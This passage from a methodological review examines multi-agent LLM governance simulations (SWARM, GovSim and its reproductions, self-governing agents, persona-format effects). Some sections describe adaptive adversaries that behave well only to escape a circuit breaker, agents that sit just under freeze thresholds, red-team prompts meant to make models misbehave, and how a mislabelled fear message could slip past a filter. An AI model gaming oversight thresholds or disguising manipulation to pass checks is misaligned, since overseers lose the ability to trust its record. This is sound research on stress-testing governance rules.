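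The strictest threshold, 0.20, also gives the highest toxicity, probably because it freezes honest agents along with everyone else. Honest agents have an average toxicity of about 0.26 at the default weights. A useful threshold has to be above their toxicity and below that of the agents it is meant to catch, so the extra points of a finer sweep probably belong in that range. The best threshold would probably also change with the weights. With equal weights, honest agents average 0.32, so a threshold of 0.35 would freeze them after only a small rise in toxicity.

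The five sweeps change one setting at a time, so they cannot find such interactions. They cover 27 settings in 135 runs, whereas a full grid over the same levels would cover 4,500 settings in 22,500 runs. The developers ran their main experiments on a MacBook Air, and at one second a run the full grid would take just over six hours. Leaving out ρ, whose effect follows from the equation, would cut the grid to 3,750 runs. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to test scripted agents only with one-at-a-time sweeps.

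### Adversaries and threshold dancers

Two of the scenarios test the rules against agents that try to get round them. The red-team scenario has four honest agents, two adversarial ones and two adaptive adversaries. An adaptive adversary that has been frozen by the circuit breaker behaves well just long enough to restore its score, then goes back to exploiting others. Trade stopped completely after an early phase of exploitation, and welfare ended at 110.12 points. The developers say the safety mechanisms eventually shut the system down.

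Toxicity in this scenario was 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300. It is averaged over accepted interactions, so it reflects only the epochs before the economy collapsed and trading stopped. Judging the rules by toxicity alone would have missed the worst failure in the set of scenarios. The developers caught it because their success criteria also require a minimum level of activity.

The adaptive adversaries use only one tactic, which a programmer wrote. Unlike the program that attacked ACAS X, they can't discover new ways around the rules, so withstanding them would be a rather narrow test of a package of rules. The developers acknowledge that all their agents come from a fixed list of types, whereas a real system would encounter unknown types.

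The other scenario has two honest agents, three cautious agents and three "threshold dancers", which keep their scores just on the safe side of the freeze limit. It produced the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, 354.80 points. Its toxicity was 0.353, and every run failed the success criteria. The developers conclude that agents can exploit all-or-nothing thresholds.

That is surely true in principle, but the scenario is weak evidence for it. Its circuit breaker is set at 0.80, and in the strict scenario, tightening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 made no difference. The rule may therefore have barely constrained the dancers. Running the same eight agents with a threshold of 0.35 would show whether their skill at staying under the limit matters.

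The description of the dancers is also inconsistent. In one place they hold p just above the threshold, which at 0.80 would make them better behaved than the average honest agent. In another they stay just below a toxicity of about 0.35, although the scenario's threshold is 0.80. Anyone rebuilding SWARM from the text would have to guess which version the code uses. They would also have to guess at the rules for accepting an interaction, which the developers call under-specified.

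### When does the economy collapse?

According to SWARM's package page, the economy undergoes a phase transition and collapses when between 37.5 and 50 per cent of agents are adversarial. Better tuning of the rules delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The critical rule is collusion detection, which looks for suspicious patterns between pairs of agents. In a demonstration included with the software, the economy collapses around epoch 12.

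In a population of eight, 37.5 per cent is three adversaries and 50 per cent is four, so the whole transition may amount to one additional adversary. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, so testing for one would mean repeating the experiment with, say, 80 and 800 agents.

Two of the seven scenarios have exactly these shares. The collusion-detection scenario has three adversarial agents out of eight and kept going, while the red-team scenario has four and collapsed. But they also differ in payoffs, in the other agents present and in whether they use collusion detection. If the project's account rests on scenarios like these, it can't separate the effect of the fourth adversary from that of the missing collusion detection. A clean test would switch agents from honest to adversarial one at a time, with everything else fixed, then repeat the series without collusion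 detection.

### Fifty-four episodes with language models

SWARM can also score LLM agents, and the developers report several small experiments to show that their findings also apply to these agents. Their largest claim is that the safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Anthropic models from 2024, was robust. They base this on 54 multi-agent episodes in which they gave the models system prompts designed to make them misbehave. None of 19 statistical comparisons was significant after the Holm correction.

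As with the search for near collisions, a null result is weak evidence if the test was unlikely to detect an effect. Suppose the 54 episodes formed two equal groups, the most favourable split. With 19 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, to count as significant. If the hostile prompts worsened behaviour by half a standard deviation, a given comparison would pass that threshold only about 12 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance, the prompts would have to shift behaviour by more than a full standard deviation. Dividing the episodes into more than two groups would lower the chance of detecting an effect.

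Holm's correction makes it easier to claim that there is no effect, and running more comparisons makes it easier still. A better approach would be to state the largest tolerable deterioration and show that the confidence interval stays below it. Even if none of the 54 episodes had failed, the data would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent. The developers acknowledge that a limited budget for model calls kept their samples small and their tests weak.

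In another result, agents with explicit safety instructions scored slightly higher on toxicity than agents without them, because the program wrongly counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. In a separate test, GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, rejected about 73 of 80 offers in a market with deceptive partners. The developers interpret this as the rational caution economists expect when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad, but it could equally be that the model rejects most offers from anyone. Testing it in a market of honest traders would distinguish the two explanations.

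### Five runs against five

The SWARM results are means and standard deviations over five seeds. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) also uses five seeds and adds significance tests, which show how little such tests can establish with so few runs.

In their simulation, 80 scripted agents sit on a network with a few well-connected hubs. Every ten steps a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, proposes a message campaign to make the agents cooperate more. The program adds variants of the campaign and deliberately manipulative alternatives, then picks one. The researchers compared three ways of picking. The unconstrained version picks the campaign that is expected to produce the most cooperation. A second version first removes campaigns that use fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or are too intense. The full version, which they call governed, also weighs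 cooperation against the risk of manipulation, multiplies the dose of each message by 0.7 and makes its effect fade faster.

The main measure is the product of cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, each between 0 and 1. In the first run, the governed version scored 0.741, the filter alone 0.733 and the unconstrained version 0.645, although the unconstrained version produced the most cooperation. Average scores over five seeds had the same order.

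For governed against unconstrained, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their ranks. All five governed runs beat all five unconstrained ones. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five, and in only two of them does one group take all the top places. The p-value is therefore

2 / 252 ≈ 0.0079

With five seeds per group, the smallest possible p-value was 2/252 ≈ 0.0079. The Bonferroni threshold for 15 comparisons was 0.05/15 ≈ 0.0033, so no effect, however large, could have been significant. One more run for each of the three versions would have lowered the smallest possible p-value to 2/924 ≈ 0.0022, which is below the threshold.

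de Curtò and de Zarzà recognised that significance was out of reach with five seeds and relied instead on Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It was 4.9 for the combined score and 10.7 for autonomy. Since researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large, they described the effects as overwhelming in practice.

A d of 10 makes luck with the seeds an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect is important. The convention for interpreting d comes from studies of people, who vary widely. In a simulation, the standard deviation reflects only the random draws, and a researcher can shrink it by averaging over more agents or more steps. Here autonomy was 0.989 in one group and 0.892 in the other, and the difference is ten times the standard deviation mainly because the standard deviation is only about 0.009. The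 same caution applies to SWARM's companion experiment with adaptive acceptance, which has a d of 11.3.

The difference in autonomy is also largely built into the equations, like SWARM's falling welfare. The program defines autonomy as 1 − 0.18 times the average product of an agent's exposure to messages and its susceptibility to them. Average susceptibility is 0.55, so one can nearly reproduce the reported autonomy from exposure alone:

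| Version | Average exposure | 1 − 0.18 × 0.55 × exposure | Reported autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed | 0.135 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Filter alone | 0.370 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| Unconstrained | 1.235 | 0.878 | 0.867 |

The governed version cuts each dose by 30 per cent and raises its decay from 6 to 9 per cent a step. Even if the messages were identical, these two changes would cut long-run exposure to 47 per cent of what it would otherwise be (0.7 × 6/9), ignoring spread between neighbours, so autonomy has to rise. If the 0.18 in the formula were zero, the governed version's lead over the unconstrained one in the combined score would shrink from 0.096 to 0.009. Nobody measured the 0.18 in people, and the sensitivity analysis varied only four other parameters, one at a time and with a single seed.

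They also conclude that filtering alone is not enough, but the governed version's advantage over the filter was not statistically significant (d = 1.0, uncorrected p = 0.22). The comparison is confounded as well. The messages the governed version selected were only 11 per cent less intense than those that passed the filter, while exposure differed by a factor of 2.7. Most of that gap probably comes from the weaker doses and faster decay rather than from choosing better messages.

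The attack in this study was mild. The language model kept proposing moral appeals with factual claims, while the researchers supplied the fear campaigns and labelled them as such. All 23 campaigns that the governed version rejected exceeded the intensity limit, so none was rejected solely because of the bans on fear and misleading claims. An adaptive adversary would have written a frightening message, labelled it a moral appeal and set its intensity just below the limit of 0.80.

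## GovSim: repeating and changing a simulated fishery

SWARM's scripted traders could not respond to a charge for harm because nobody had written a response for them. In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a language model makes every decision, so the agents can react to anything they read. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to test whether groups of LLM agents can share a resource without destroying it. Two other teams have since repeated the experiment, and others have changed its story, prompts and rules.

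### Ten tons each

Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch. A mayor then announces the catches, and the agents discuss them in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most twelve months, but the agents are told only that it lasts "many months", so they can't plan to empty the lake in the last one.

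If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, it will hold 2(h − x) next month. The stock doesn't shrink as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h, so x ≤ h/2

Starting with a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. That is 10 tons per agent each month, or 120 tons over twelve months. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent ends with 20 tons instead of 120.

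Piatti and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2024. They used the fishery and two other stories with the same mathematics, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, and made five runs of each. GPT-4o kept the resource alive for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in one. The smaller models failed every time, and most of them emptied the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the most powerful models could sustain a shared resource. (Fifteen runs are too few to rank the models at the top.)

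They also tried universalisation, a remedy from moral philosophy that involves asking "what if everybody does that?" before acting. They added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the fish population would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated number of tons. On average, groups then survived four months longer.

In a mild form of red-teaming, a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.46, so the drop could easily be chance. The newcomer did make catches much less equal.

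### The same passes and failures

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, set out to repeat the main results. The published code had outdated dependencies and broken setup files, so they had to repair it before running it. (Piatti's team later fixed the files.) They had about 70 hours of computing time, which limited them to the fishery and to three runs per condition. They left out the largest open models because of their size and the Claude models because of their price.

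They reran eight of the original models, and each passed or failed as before. They also added four models and a new scenario about household rubbish. The table gives the average number of months survived.

| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the universalisation sentence | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1 | 12 | 12 |
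| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | not tested |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

Three runs can confirm only a clear pass or a clear failure. A model that survives all three could still have a true survival rate as low as 29 per cent. The choice of models also made it easier to match the original results. Five models had survived at least once in the original study, and the reproduction covered only two of them, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. It left out Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-110B and GPT-4, which had survived in only some of their runs and would have been a harder test.

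The reproduction matches the original less closely in the details. Both Llama-3 models lasted exactly one month in every original run and exactly two in every run of the reproduction. Piatti and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 70B model, while Curvo and colleagues ran the full one. But both teams used the same 8B model, so compression can't fully explain the difference.

Some of the reproduction's figures also contradict each other. A group that empties a 100-ton lake in its first month catches 20 tons per agent. Curvo and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B groups survived for one month in every run but caught an average of 32.7 tons per agent. Even in two months, a group can take at most 150 tons, or 30 per agent. Either one of the columns contains an error or the code counts something other than what the text describes. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect which models passed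 or failed, but comparing reported catches with the maximum possible catch can reveal such mistakes without a rerun.

### From fish to rubbish

In the rubbish story, Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but changed the description. Five housemates share a home where rubbish piles up. Removing it takes time and money, and the house becomes unlivable if the pile reaches 100 units. Eight of the models that had failed the fishery also played this version, and five of them survived every run.

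Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also noticed that the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which never happened when the agents were fishing. People often rotate chores, so the models may have picked up the habit from their training text.

Another possible explanation is that a model may simply favor certain numbers. High answers do the damage in the fishery and low answers do it in the house, so a model that tends to answer "20" in any story would empty the lake and keep the house clean, even if it had no attitude to losses. One could test this by keeping the fish and asking each agent how much of its share to leave in the lake instead of how much to catch. Whatever the reason, a pass in one story is poor evidence that a model will restrain itself in another, even when the two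 are formally the same game.

Changing the language had less effect on survival. With Japanese instructions, the fishery again lasted twelve months under DeepSeek-V3 and one month under GPT-4o-mini, while under GPT-4o it lasted eleven months instead of twelve. Curvo and colleagues saw no significant difference in behaviour, although DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 tons per agent to 86.

They also mixed strong and weak models in one group:

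| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

The agents can't talk before the first harvest, so the weak models overfish before the others can object. In a group with one GPT-4o-mini, that agent took 20 tons and the others took 10 each, leaving 40 tons, which grew to 80. The others then persuaded it to accept a limit of 10 tons, but the sustainable catch had already dropped to 8 tons each, so the group had to cut back later.

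Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect score, but with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, the fishery collapsed within four months. DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the fishery for the whole year with one GPT-4o-mini agent in their group. Testing each model only with copies of itself would have hidden this difference, which matters if agents from several companies will share a system.

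### The principle or the number

Curvo and colleagues reused the original prompts, so they also repeated any flaw in them. The universalisation sentence combines an instruction to imagine everyone behaving alike with the answer to a calculation that many of the models could not do. In Piatti and colleagues' tests, models that were better at working out the sustainable catch also survived longer, which suggests that arithmetic was a weak spot.

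Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) examined this in the second published reproduction, *Reproducibility Study*. The added sentence helped, as it had in the first reproduction, but they traced most of the improvement to the number, which corrected the earlier explanation of why the sentence works. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numerical guidance did consistently better than abstract ethical ones.

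They also revised the claim about size. Some recent small models kept the fishery going, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. "Only the largest models cooperate" fairly described the models Piatti and colleagues tested, but size was a proxy for something that developers could also improve in other ways.

Non-numerical information given to the agents can also change the result. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how they regarded one another. Friendly relations generally led to more sustainable fishing than hostile ones. More surprisingly, with three agents, stating that all relations were neutral gave a lower sustainability score than saying nothing about relations in 11 of 12 comparisons. These comparisons share four baselines,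 one for each model, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons. Still, adding a "neutral" sentence as a control may itself affect the result.

### Why a seed does not fix a run

Piatti and colleagues used five seeds and set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and temperature governs how a program picks one. At a positive temperature, the program draws a token at random. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

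In practice, fixing the random seed often doesn't make a run repeatable. Curvo and colleagues list a single seed, 42, among their fixed settings, but their three runs with three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted three, four and twelve simulated months. The seed fixes only the simulation's own random draws, such as who gets the fish when the agents ask for more than the lake holds, and not what happens on a company's server.

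*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains how the same prompt can produce different text depending on how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer calculates 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ as 0 if it adds first, but as 0.1 if it subtracts first. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up these sums. A busy server can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

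CovidSim's results varied between runs because its threads finished in an unpredictable order. Many programmers had blamed the same cause for variation in language models' output, but Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's calculations repeat exactly as long as the batch stays the same. The batch changes unpredictably with the number of other people using the server.

To measure the effect, the lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

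A changed catch affects the simulated lake, unlike a change in wording such as whether Feynman came from Queens or New York City. If one catch decision in 1,000 came out differently on a rerun, about 6 per cent of full reruns would contain at least one changed catch, because each has 60 such decisions (five agents over twelve months). The other agents then read about the changed catch and respond to it. The chat before each harvest gives the runs many more chances to diverge.

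The lab also rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depend on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. With this change, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work to offer a deterministic mode. Researchers can use this mode if they run a model on their own machines, but not if they pay a company for answers from its server.

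### When the model itself changes

Small numerical differences average out over enough runs, but a change of model does not. Curvo and colleagues requested OpenAI's models by dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which should give the same version for as long as OpenAI offers it. They requested DeepSeek-V3 by the undated name deepseek-chat, so anyone who runs their script later may get a different model without noticing.

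Providers can also withdraw dated versions. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), a review of 85 software engineering papers that used language models, includes a study that relied mostly on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, though *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that differences in hardware or in how a program splits text into tokens can still change the output.

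For downloadable models, a team can record exactly which files it used. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study from a different field, lists each model's repository and commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the files. If the GovSim studies had listed these details, readers could have seen at once that the two Llama-3-70B models were different.

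A team using a hosted model can save the model's answers so that others can repeat the analysis after the model is no longer available. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) comes with complete transcripts of every benchmark run and a software container that fixes the version of every program other than the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, sensibly treats its saved measurements as the reference for checking the published numbers, and its code and protocol as the reference for repeating the study on new models.

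Saved answers fit only the prompts that produced them, which seriously limits their use in a simulation. If someone changes a single catch in the first month of GovSim, every agent reads a different report, and the archive has no reply to it. Researchers can therefore use a transcript to confirm what happened in a run, but they need a working model to see what would have happened under another rule. The transcript does preserve the exact situation in which an agent made each decision, so a researcher can give a model that situation again with one detail changed.

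### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses an extension of GovSim called GovSim-SelfGovern. The agents write the governance rules themselves, whereas in most simulations of such rules the researcher writes them. Each rule is a short Python program that can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. Before the agents vote on a proposal, a sandbox runs it on a copy of the game and lists its immediate effects. The sandbox rejects any proposal that breaks the game's basic rules, for example by creating resources from nothing. A proposal that wins a majority becomes law and runs automatically in every later round.

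Rehm also made it possible for agents to starve. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, so five need 35. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and one without savings drops out for good. Eight models played each of the lake's three versions five times with the power to make laws and five times without it, which gives 40 runs per condition. The table shows how many runs reached the twelfth round without anyone starving.

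| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | falls to 32.5 tons, but averages 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | falls to 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help groups survive under abundance, but the evidence is only suggestive. Rehm paired the runs by model and seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did (p = .035). The Holm correction for six comparisons raises the p-value to .211.

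The gain is also uneven across models. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, nearly half of the net gain of nine runs. Five models improved, two stayed the same, and Mistral Small 4 got worse. If each model is counted once, a five-to-one split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone. A sustainable catch of 28 tons supports only four of the five agents, so without savings someone has to leave or starve. Two changes each raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. One let the models reason at length before proposing and voting, and the other gave the group a treasury of 100 units to share out. All eleven successful groups in the reasoning condition had expelled members, while ten of the eleven with a treasury kept all five. Rehm's measure counts starvation as failure but not expulsion, so a group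 that expels four agents and keeps one alive scores as a success.

Rehm also replaced GovSim's over-usage measure, the share of catches above the sustainable threshold. Piatti and colleagues define that threshold for the whole group, so it is 50 tons when the lake is full. Rehm applied the definition literally and found that single catches almost never exceeded the threshold. Yet in Curvo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini agents who took 20 tons each scored 100 per cent over-usage, which is consistent with a limit of 10 tons. The published formula and the working code apparently differed, so a team that rebuilt GovSim from the text would have got different over-usage scores.

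### Replaying one vote

The groups on the smallest lake did consider expelling members. Across all three lakes, about one in six proposals in the ordinary runs with laws would have expelled someone immediately, and voters passed only 1.6 per cent of these. They were more willing to pass laws that would expel someone only if a future condition was met. The sandbox lists only immediate effects, so the ballot showed no expulsions for these laws.

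This pattern doesn't show that the ballot made the difference, since the two kinds of law also differed in author, timing and content. Rerunning the simulation with another ballot wouldn't settle it either, because the first changed vote would alter the laws, catches and discussions in every later round.

Rehm instead took one law from the log of a finished run, kept everything else fixed, and edited the law to remove an agent either immediately or in a later round. The preview named the agent if the removal was immediate and showed no effects if it was delayed. In each version, the voters saw the same lake, the same author and nearly the same code, and voted once. Repeating the vote averages out random variation, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the edit. The full design had 2,382 usable ballots.

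Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3 per cent of the time and the deferred one 54.7 per cent. To test whether voters simply prefer laws that take effect later, Rehm wrote a harmless twin of each version, which raised the agent's catch limit instead of removing it. Voters approved the immediate twin about 60 per cent of the time and the deferred twin about 63 per cent, so delay by itself made little difference.

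The voters had also noticed the removal. Two thirds of those who voted on the deferred law from a summary mentioned it in their reasons, as did 80 per cent when Rehm showed them the full code instead. Approval fell for both versions, but the deferred removal still passed far more often, at 35.4 per cent against 4.2.

It is tempting to conclude that the preview alone moves approval from 8 to 55 per cent, but the edit changed two things: what voters saw and when the removal would happen. Further ballots partly separate them. (The 32.6 per cent comes from the main replay and the other figures from a follow-up.)

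| When the law removes the agent | Ballot names the agent | Ballot does not name the agent |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| In a later round | 32.6% | 55.0% |

Within each row, the law is the same and only the ballot changes, which makes a difference of 6 or 22 points. The differences are larger within each column, where the law changes. A voter could have good reason to prefer a deferred removal, because the crisis that triggers it may never come. Even the unnamed ballot in the top row stated that one agent would be removed, so these results don't show what happens when the preview omits an immediate removal.

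Naming the victim of a deferred removal lowered approval by 38.6 points when the voter was the victim and by 5.5 points when another agent was.

In a separate set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept a simpler removal law fixed and added one short note to the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community and 2.5 per cent with a note about self-interest. Telling voters that removal required evidence and a prior warning lowered approval of removing someone else by 28 points on average, while telling them that the removed agent would die lowered it by only 10 points.

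The thousands of ballots measure the response to two laws very precisely, but they don't show how voters would treat a differently written law, which Rehm lists among the study's limitations. A frozen vote also has no consequences, so it can't show whether approving the law would have saved the group. One of the live experiments suggests that approval is not enough. When a single agent could pass laws without a vote, every proposed expulsion took effect, but only 15 per cent of the groups on the smallest lake survived without starvation. The lone rulers passed slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote.

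## How the wording of a persona changes a simulated society

In GovSim, one extra sentence in an agent's memory could determine whether the fish survived. Most LLM agents also read a persona, a short description of who they are meant to be. Its layout, which researchers usually overlook in favour of its content, can also change how agents behave. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a persona written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. Pairs of agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent of the time with the list.

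A difference this large would outweigh the effect being measured in most tests of a governance rule. If someone used these agents to test a sanction for failing to cooperate, the sanction could raise cooperation by at most 1.8 points with the paragraph and by up to 77 points with the list, so the same rule could look useless or powerful.

### Three versions of one persona

The agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. In each round, both players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who always cooperate finish with 30 points each, compared with 10 each if they always defect.

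Ye and colleagues tested four models, with 30 runs per condition. They used the same 30 seeds in every condition, which let them compare the runs in pairs. For GPT-5.2, cooperation was 75.2 points lower with the list than with the paragraph (95 per cent confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The two versions read as follows.

| Paragraph | List |
|---|---|
| "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff." | "Maximize your long-term payoff" |
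| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns," | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" |
| "and adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" |
| "while staying competitive." | "Stay strategic and competitive" |

A third version, a table, has the list's four phrases word for word, with the labels "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style" beside them.

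The paragraph and list versions of the persona differ in wording as well as layout, so the team is only roughly right to treat all three versions as one persona in different formats. In the paragraph, staying competitive is a condition on the strategy. In the list, it is a separate command, ranked equally with maximising the long-term payoff, and a model could read it as an instruction to beat the opponent.

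The list and the table make a cleaner comparison because they use identical phrases. GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the list, and Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, cooperated 63 points more. The labels still add a little information, because they mark the payoff as the goal and competitiveness as only a style.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about 36 points less with either the list or the table than with the paragraph, while the list and the table differed by only 0.3 points. Gemini seems to have responded to the wording, and GPT-5.2 to the layout or the labels. Cooperation by DeepSeek-V3.2 never changed by more than 7.7 points. One way to separate the effects of wording and layout would be to put the paragraph's exact phrases on bulleted lines.

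The two agents in each GPT-5.2 pair nearly always made the same choice, and exploitation was rare. If every lost act of cooperation had been part of a switch from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the average payoff would have fallen by 2 × 0.752 = 1.50 points a round, and it fell by 1.48. The wide confidence interval also implies a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points between runs. Most pairs with the list probably settled into defection while a few cooperated almost throughout, rather than every pair cooperating a quarter of the time.

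The program could exaggerate such effects because it records a defection if it can't read an agent's answer after one retry. A layout that produced more unreadable answers would lower measured cooperation without changing any agent's choice, so a study like this should report the number of unreadable answers.

The team also varied the description of the game and the format of the history shown to agents, always with the paragraph persona. For GPT-5.2, changing the description shifted cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and changing the history format shifted it by up to 6.2. One description called defecting the riskier choice, although defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so this change also affected more than presentation. For Gemini, the history format shifted cooperation by up to 13.8 points, but this effect was not statistically significant, while the smaller effect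 for GPT-5.2 was. Nobody repeated these tests with the list persona, so the description or the history format might matter much more there.

### When the opponent reacts

A change in one agent's behaviour can grow or shrink once other agents respond to it. To measure this, Ye and colleagues define sensitivity as the absolute difference between the average outcomes under two versions of a prompt:

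S = | average outcome with version 1 − average outcome with version 2 |

They measured it first against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and the last, known as tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The average of the four sensitivities is S_fixed. They then let two agents with the same model and persona play each other, which gives S_LLM. The interaction gap is

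A = S_LLM − S_fixed

For GPT-5.2 and the change from paragraph to list, the gap is A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. A positive gap means the change had a larger effect between two LLM agents than against the fixed programs.

Suppose an agent in a ten-round game cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, and a new persona only changes its first move to defection. If it plays a program that always cooperates, its cooperation falls from 100 to 90 per cent. If it plays a copy of itself, both agents defect in the first round and copy each other's defection in every round after that, so cooperation falls from 100 per cent to zero.

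The table gives the results for two changes of persona. (Some gaps differ in the last digit from the subtraction because of rounding.)

| Model | Paragraph to list: S_fixed | S_LLM | Gap | Paragraph to table: S_fixed | S_LLM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
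| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

With DeepSeek, the list changed cooperation by 10 points on average against the fixed programs but by only 1.3 points between two DeepSeek agents. One possible reason is that two such agents cooperate in nearly every round whatever their persona, which would leave little room for a difference.

In the right half of the table, however, the paragraph and table versions gave nearly identical cooperation rates between two GPT-5.2 agents, but rates 59 points apart, on average, against the fixed programs. A researcher who tested only pairs of GPT-5.2 agents would have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable. Whether interaction amplifies a difference therefore depends on which versions are compared as well as on the model.

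The appendix covers 12 comparisons of prompts for each of the four models, or 48 gaps in all. Of these, 9 show amplification, 15 show dampening and 24 show no detectable difference. The butterfly effect of the title, in which a small change grows as it spreads, is therefore real for some changes of persona but not typical of the whole set. (With 48 intervals at the 95 per cent level, two or three would exclude zero by chance.)

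The gap also includes any effect of how the prompts describe the opponent, in addition to the effect of interaction. Agents facing a fixed program read that the opponent follows an unknown fixed policy, while paired agents read that the other player is a model with the same prompt framing. The second description alone could encourage an agent to expect its partner to choose as it does. Giving both groups the same description would remove this difference.

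### The same actions with different targets

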